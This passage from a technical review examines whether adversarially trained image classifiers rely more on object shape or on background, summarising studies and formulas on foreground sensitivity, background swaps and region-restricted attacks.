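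*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) gives the same warning about its own comparison, in which all the most robust models had adversarial training. Among those models, robustness was highest when shape bias was about 50% and lower on either side, which suggests that more shape bias doesn't always make a model more robust. The size of the training perturbations also varied with shape bias, so we can't conclude that balancing shape and texture causes robustness either.

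### Which claims survive

The evidence still supports the claim about preference, that adversarially trained models follow shape much more often than standard models when shape and texture conflict in stylised images. Several groups found this with L2 and L-infinity training, in CNNs and a transformer, and Kim and colleagues reproduced it while criticising the test. The result only compares models with each other, and doesn't show that robust models rely on shape as much as people do.

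The evidence only partly supports the claim that robust models rely more on shape and less on texture than standard models do. Robust models lose less accuracy than standard ones when saturating an image or converting it to black and white removes fine surface detail, and they usually lose more when scrambling breaks up shape. But none of these studies compares standard and robust models across a range of shape and texture suppression matched for damage. Repeating Jiang and colleagues' experiment on pairs of networks that differ only in adversarial training would test the claim more directly.

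Little evidence supports the stronger claim that adversarial training makes networks better at recognising shapes. The gains on silhouettes vary widely, the gain on edge drawings is small, and most robust models have lower shape scores on REFINED-BIAS than the standard model.

Robust models respond less to faint detail, which explains most of this pattern even if they are no better at recognising shapes. This also suggests that "texture" is too broad a category. A perturbation of 4/255 does not erase a cheetah's spots, a strawberry's seeds or the blue sky in airplane photographs, but it may erase a faint pattern in an animal's fur. This may be why robust models still recognise the bold textures in REFINED-BIAS about as well as its shapes.

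## Object against background: which part of the image robust models use

The statement that robust models use shape, not background texture, joins two separate contrasts. One is between shape and texture, and the other is between the object and its background. An object has a texture, and a background contains shapes:

| Photograph of a ship | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| Object | the outline of the hull | rust on the hull |
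| Background | the outline of a harbour crane | ripples on the water |

A model could switch from texture to shape and still depend on the background, for example by recognising a ship from the shape of the cranes behind it. The tests in the previous section don't rule this out. Shuffling patches breaks up the cranes as well as the hull, and style transfer repaints the whole picture, so neither separates the object from the background. Silhouettes have no background, so they show how well a model classifies without one, but not whether it uses one when present.

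### Noise on one region at a time

Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, built a dataset called RIVAL10 to separate the two regions. It has about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, such as ship, bird and truck, and paid workers traced the object in each one. The researchers added random noise to the object alone, then to the background alone, and measured accuracy each time. Let $a_{\text{fg}}$ be the accuracy with noise on the object (the foreground), $a_{\text{bg}}$ the accuracy with noise on the background, and $\bar a$ the mean of the two. The relative foreground sensitivity is

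$$\text{RFS} = \frac{a_{\text{bg}} - a_{\text{fg}}}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1-\bar a)}.$$

The sensitivity ranges from −1 to 1, and a positive value means that noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background. The denominator is the largest gap possible between two accuracies with the same mean. If a model scores 90% with a noisy background and 70% with a noisy object, the mean is 80%. The largest possible gap is then 40 points (100% and 60%), so the sensitivity is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. A model that scores 60% and 40% has the same 20-point gap, but its mean of 50% allows a gap of 100 points, so its sensitivity is only 0.2.

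Moayeri, Pope and colleagues froze each network and trained a new final layer for the ten classes. All the networks then classified at least 90% of the clean test images correctly, so differences in clean accuracy had little effect on the comparison. ResNets with L2 adversarial training had the lowest relative foreground sensitivity of any group tested, well below standard ResNets. They were also among the models that lost the most accuracy when the researchers painted the background grey.

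The researchers used GradCAM to make heat maps of the locations in a network's last feature layer that most support its answer, then measured how much the marked area overlapped the object. The average overlap was similar across models with very different foreground sensitivities, so a heat map that covers the object is weak evidence that a model ignores the background.

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, extended the comparison to 20 robust networks, with one ResNet-18 and one ResNet-50 trained at each of five L2 perturbation sizes from 0.25 to 5 and five L-infinity sizes from 0.5/255 to 8/255. On RIVAL10, training with either norm lowered relative foreground sensitivity. Larger training perturbations lowered it more, although the first study had found that their size made little difference.

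Salient ImageNet-1M marks the core regions of photographs, the parts that belong to the class itself, in all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Replacing the object with the core region in the formula gives the relative core sensitivity. On this dataset, it fell with L2 training but not with L-infinity training.

Adding noise to the background is an indirect test of whether a model relies on it. The noise covers the background with a strong new pattern, which may itself cause errors even if the model never used the original background.

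### Exchanging the background

A more direct test replaces the background with a real one from another photograph. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, cut out objects from nine broad ImageNet classes and pasted them onto new backgrounds to make a dataset called ImageNet-9. In one version the new background comes from a photograph of the same class, and in another from a random class. Both versions have the same cut-and-paste flaws, so the difference in accuracy, called the background gap, measures the effect of a misleading background. A standard ResNet-50 scored 82.3% with same-class backgrounds and 76.3% with random ones, a gap of 6.0 points.

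Backgrounds carry a lot of information about the class. When Xiao and colleagues trained networks on pictures without the object, the networks classified roughly 40% to 50% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 11% for guessing.

Waterbirds is a similar dataset with two classes, landbirds and waterbirds. In 95% of its training pictures, the background matches the bird. The test set is split evenly between matching and mismatched pictures, and the gap in accuracy between the two shows how much a model depends on the background. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi trained a new final layer on Waterbirds for each of their networks, while ImageNet-9 needed no retraining. The table shows how many robust networks had a larger gap than a standard network.

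| | L2 training | L-infinity training |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

L2 training clearly increased the use of backgrounds, and the gap grew almost steadily with the size of the training perturbations. Replacing a same-class background with a random one removed 18.9% of the accuracy of the ResNet-50 trained at L2 size 5, compared with 9.7% for the standard ResNet-50. The L-infinity counts are about what we would expect if the direction of each difference were random, so they don't show that L-infinity training in general increases the use of backgrounds.

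Tests on other architectures gave similar results. A wide ResNet-50 trained at L2 size 5 had a background gap 50% larger than its standard counterpart, and the difference was in the same direction for five further architectures trained at L2 size 3. But some wide ResNets with L-infinity training seemed to use the background less than the standard one.

### Could lower accuracy explain the gaps?

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, and less accurate networks tend to depend more on backgrounds even without adversarial training. Among the standard networks that Xiao and colleagues tested, a MobileNet with 67.9% accuracy on ImageNet had a background gap of 13.6 points, more than twice that of the ResNet-50, with 77.6% accuracy. The robust ResNet-50s of Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi had clean accuracies between 54.5% and 74.1%. A standard network trained to a similarly low accuracy would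 have been a useful control, like the undertrained network of Zhang and Zhu in the shape experiments.

Accuracy can't explain the difference between the norms, though, because the L2 and L-infinity networks form pairs with similar clean accuracy. For example, the ResNet-50 trained at L2 size 3 scored 62.8%, and the one trained at L-infinity size 4/255 scored 63.9%. If low accuracy alone caused the larger gaps, both norms should have produced them about equally often.

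Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi tried to account for differences in accuracy by using two other test sets. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur and other distortions to whole photographs, so it damages both the object and the background. ObjectNet contains photographs workers took of household objects in their own homes, with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints, and 113 of its classes are also in ImageNet. The ratio of ImageNet-C accuracy to ImageNet accuracy was about the same for standard and robust networks. With ObjectNet, robust networks had a lower ratio than standard ones, and the researchers concluded that robust networks do worse specifically when the usual link between object and background is broken.

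This argument has two weaknesses. ObjectNet changes the object's rotation and the viewpoint as well as the background, so the robust networks may have had trouble with unfamiliar views of the object. The ratio is also a fair comparison only if ObjectNet accuracy normally falls in proportion to ImageNet accuracy. If two standard networks scored 75% and 60% on ImageNet, and 30% and 18% on ObjectNet, the ratio would fall from 0.4 to 0.3 without any adversarial training.

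### Why the norm used in training may matter

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi explain the difference between norms with a linear model. It predicts a number $y$ from inputs $x$ with weights $\theta$. Some inputs are core features, which determine $y$ (apart from noise), and the rest are spurious features, which only correlate with the core ones. We can think of these as the object and the background. An attacker with a budget of $\varepsilon$ can raise the prediction error from $|y - \theta \cdot x|$ to

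$$|y - \theta \cdot x| + \varepsilon\,\|\theta\|_q,$$

where $\|\theta\|_q$ is the dual norm of the weights, as in the formula for a linear classifier's minimum perturbation. If the data follow a Gaussian distribution and $\sigma_\theta^2$ is the mean squared error without an attack, the mean squared error under attack is

$$\sigma_\theta^2 + 2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\varepsilon\,\sigma_\theta\,\|\theta\|_q + \varepsilon^2\,\|\theta\|_q^2.$$

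Adversarial training therefore allows some extra ordinary error to get weights with a smaller dual norm, and which weights have a small dual norm depends on the attacker's norm. Suppose one object feature and one background feature usually rise and fall together. A model can put a weight of 1 on the object feature, or 0.5 on each. The table shows how far an attacker with a budget of 0.1 can shift each model's prediction.

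| Weights (object, background) | L1 attack | L2 attack | L-infinity attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.1 |

An L1 or L2 limit applies to the whole perturbation, so the more an attacker changes the background, the less it can change the object. This makes a model that uses both harder to mislead. Under an L-infinity limit of 0.1, an attacker can change every input value by 0.1 at once, so changing the background doesn't reduce how much it can change the object. A model facing this attacker therefore gains no robustness from using the background, and it loses accuracy whenever the background is misleading.

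The exception is a background feature that varies more than the object feature. If it varies three times as much, a weight of 0.5/3, or about 0.17, has the same effect on the prediction as 0.5 had before. The L-infinity attacker can then shift the prediction by only 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.17) = 0.067, so the model benefits from using the background. A real example might be the difference between blue water and green grass, which is many times larger than 8/255, while the difference between two kinds of plumage may be small enough for an attacker to erase.

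Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi computed the best weights for a model with two core and three spurious features. As the perturbation budget grew, adversarial training under the L1 and L2 norms shifted more of the weight to the spurious features. L-infinity training did so only after the researchers multiplied the spurious features by a large enough factor. When they broke the correlation between core and spurious features, performance fell more for models that used all five features than for models restricted to the core ones.

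They suggest that scale also explains why L-infinity training lowered sensitivity to the object on RIVAL10 but not to core regions on Salient ImageNet-1M. RIVAL10 has ten classes with very different backgrounds. Salient ImageNet-1M has 1,000 classes, and many of their backgrounds are so similar that a small change can make one resemble the typical background of another class. This explanation is plausible but still a conjecture.

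The theorem gives only the formula for the error under attack, and the claims about which features a model relies on come from solving that formula for particular examples. The theorem assumes that core and spurious features occupy separate inputs, which suits backgrounds better than a cue such as an object's colour. It also describes the average over all possible data, so it doesn't cover networks trained on a limited dataset.

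The example's baseline is also unrealistic, because ordinary training of this linear model puts no weight on spurious features, whereas standard image classifiers already use backgrounds. L-infinity training can't reduce reliance that is already zero, so the theory can't explain why it seemed to reduce reliance on backgrounds in the wide ResNets, as Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi acknowledge.

Another explanation is that robust networks respond less to faint detail, and this doesn't require a trade-off between budgets. Fine details of the bill or feet may distinguish landbirds from waterbirds, and if a network can't use them, the background is the best evidence left. This explanation would also predict larger gaps for less accurate networks, but not the difference between the norms.

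### A spurious cue can raise robust accuracy

If a model can gain robustness by using the background, a high robustness score might partly reflect the background. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi tested this with an artificial colour cue on CIFAR-10. They made most images from the first five classes redder and most images from the other five greener by adding 0.25 to one colour channel. In the strongest version, 95% of images followed this rule. They trained ResNet-18s in the ordinary way on these images, then attacked the models on test images with the same cue.

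Accuracy under attack increased with the strength of the cue. The advantage of the strongest cue over the weakest was up to four times as large under attack as on clean images. Results were similar when the cue was brightness instead of colour. The researchers also fine-tuned their ImageNet networks on the two versions of ImageNet-9. A background that matched the class usually raised accuracy under attack more than it raised clean accuracy.

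The formula for a linear classifier shows how this can happen. Suppose an image has a margin of 0.1 and the absolute weights sum to 1, so the minimum perturbation is 0.1. Now add a colour input that is 0.25 above its neutral value, with a weight of 0.4. The margin grows by 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1 and the sum of the weights grows by 0.4. The minimum perturbation therefore rises to 0.2/1.4, or about 0.14. In this model, a cue helps whenever an attacker needs a larger change to erase it (here 0.25) than to overcome the other evidence (here 0.1). If the image has the wrong colour, the cue subtracts 0.1 from the margin instead, and both the margin and the minimum perturbation fall to zero.

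A test set usually has the same typical backgrounds as the training set, so we can't tell from robust accuracy or the average minimum perturbation whether a model resists attacks because it recognises the object or because it relies on a cue that is hard to erase.

Using the background less might also make a model more robust. *Can Attention Masks Improve Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) notes that removing the background leaves an attacker fewer pixels to change. In *Top-GAP*, Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024) trained networks to base each answer on a limited number of locations in the image. They report over 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 without adversarial training, and up to 5% higher accuracy on datasets such as Waterbirds. Gradient masking could account for part of the robustness figure, because the method pushes most of the network's output map towards zero and the figure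 comes from a 20-step PGD attack. Still, the gains on Waterbirds suggest that a model can be robust without depending on backgrounds.

### Generated backgrounds and newer models

Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues (2024), in *ObjectCompose*, used an image generator to repaint the background of ImageNet photographs while keeping the object. Some new backgrounds followed a description of the original scene, and others were bright colours or rich textures. For the last group, the researchers adjusted the generator's inputs until a standard ResNet-50 failed. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-50s on 1,000 photographs. The L2 network shown is the one whose accuracy on the original pictures is closest to that of the 4/255 network.

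| Training | Original | Same scene | Colour | Texture | Built to fool the standard ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.5% | 93.9% | 88.2% | 85.5% | 2.0% |
| L-infinity, 0.5/255 | 95.2% | 87.9% | 70.8% | 69.7% | 10.8% |
| L-infinity, 4/255 | 83.2% | 79.0% | 53.2% | 54.6% | 18.1% |
| L2 | 80.9% | 73.7% | 44.4% | 48.0% | 14.7% |

With colour backgrounds, the standard network kept 90% of its original accuracy, the 4/255 network 64% and the L2 network 55%. Repainting by itself doesn't explain these differences, because the standard and 4/255 networks both kept about 95% when the new background showed the same kind of scene. Lower accuracy on the original pictures doesn't fully explain them, because the network trained at 0.5/255 was 3.3 points behind the standard one on those pictures but 17.4 points behind on colour backgrounds.

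These results are stronger evidence against L-infinity training than those from ImageNet-9, but they have their own bias. Malik and colleagues chose photographs that a group of standard networks, including a ResNet-50, classified correctly, which favours standard networks. For colours and textures, they also reported results for the generator prompt that lowered accuracy most. Robust networks respond strongly to bold patterns, so a garish background, like noise, may have distracted them rather than removed a cue they relied on.

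The backgrounds in the last column were built to fool the standard ResNet-50, so that column doesn't show an advantage for robust training. Other standard networks scored between 14% and 32% on the same pictures, so the robust networks did no better than we would expect of any network that wasn't the target.

None of these studies tested an adversarially trained transformer. In the RIVAL10 experiments, the relative foreground sensitivity of standard transformers rose as the noise became stronger, while that of ResNets stayed about the same. After the researchers trained a new final layer on pictures with grey backgrounds, only transformers classified such pictures without losing accuracy. These differences between transformers and ResNets may not hold after adversarial training.

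The robust networks in these studies are also less accurate than the best current ones. On clean images, the ResNet-50 that Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi used at 4/255 is about 15 percentage points less accurate than the most robust ImageNet model on the RobustBench leaderboard. If low accuracy causes part of the dependence on backgrounds, newer robust models may depend on them less.

A test of newer models should also vary the size of the object. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, pasted ImageNet objects at several sizes onto their own background or a random one. They tested only networks without adversarial training. When the object filled a quarter of the image, a ResNet-50 scored 65.9% on the original background and 46.6% on a random one. When it filled a sixteenth, the scores were 38.6% and 8.7%. Objects fill about half of an average ImageNet image, so tests on ordinary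 images may miss much of a model's dependence on backgrounds.

### Attacks confined to the object or the background

Restricting a perturbation to the object or the background can show whether changing that region alone is enough to change the classifier's answer. A picture of an unrestricted perturbation doesn't show this, because both regions change. If an attack alters only background pixels and the answer changes, the object is intact, so the change to the background caused the new answer.

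*Localized Adversarial Training for Increased Accuracy and Robustness in Image Classification* (2019) describes a background attack on a standard Inception v3 network. A program drew a box around the object, and PGD could change only the pixels outside it. The network's average confidence in the correct class fell from 0.71 to 0.0002. The box sometimes missed a few of the object's pixels, so PGD could change those too.

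In *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) compared the object and background regions using an L0 attack that changes a single pixel by any amount and doesn't use gradients. The table shows how often the attack succeeded on standard networks.

| | Any pixel | Object only | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 43.4% | 41.6% | 18.2% |
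| ImageNet, AlexNet | 11.2% | 10.7% | 6.9% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 3.6% | 3.1% | 1.0% |

Limiting the attack to the object hardly weakened it, but limiting it to the background cut its success rate by about half or more. The ImageNet tests used only 420 images per network, so the ResNet-50 figures represent 15, 13 and 4 images. But the pattern was the same in all six networks tested, which suggests that they are more sensitive to single pixels on the object than in the background.

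Neither study compared standard networks with adversarially trained ones. A minimum-norm attack could do this by resetting every pixel outside the chosen region after each step. Let $r$ be the minimum L-infinity perturbation for the whole image, and $r_{\text{obj}}$ and $r_{\text{bg}}$ the minimums when only the object or only the background can change. In a linear model without pixel limits, each is the margin divided by the sum of the absolute weights in its region, so

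$$\frac{1}{r} = \frac{1}{r_{\text{obj}}} + \frac{1}{r_{\text{bg}}}.$$

If $r_{\text{obj}}$ is 3/255 and $r_{\text{bg}}$ is 6/255, then $r$ is 2/255, and the background's share of the total sensitivity is $r/r_{\text{bg}}$, or one third. We can use this share to compare models fairly even when their robustness is very different. For example, a standard model might have minimums of 0.3/255 for the object and 0.6/255 for the background, while a robust model has 9/255 and 12/255. The robust model is harder to fool through either region, but the background's share is 43%, compared with 33% for the standard model. The formula is only approximate for a deep network, so we would have to measure all three minimums. We should also test both models on the same images and regions, so that differences in area affect them equally.

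The result also depends on where we draw the line between object and background. *Towards Robustness against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes two ways to draw it. One uses a segmentation program to find the object's pixels. The other predicts where people would look and treats the rest as background, which could include a plain part of the object, such as a ship's hull.

A large $r_{\text{bg}}$ from a background-only attack doesn't show that a model ignores the background, because the model may rely on a cue that is hard to erase, such as the blue sky behind an airplane. An attacker might have to change many pixel values by 0.4 to make the sky look like grass, so $r_{\text{bg}}$ would be very large even if the model relied on the sky. Swapping the background distinguishes this model from one that ignores the background, because only the model that relies on the sky changes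 its answer. A small $r_{\text{bg}}$ is still evidence that a model is sensitive to the background.
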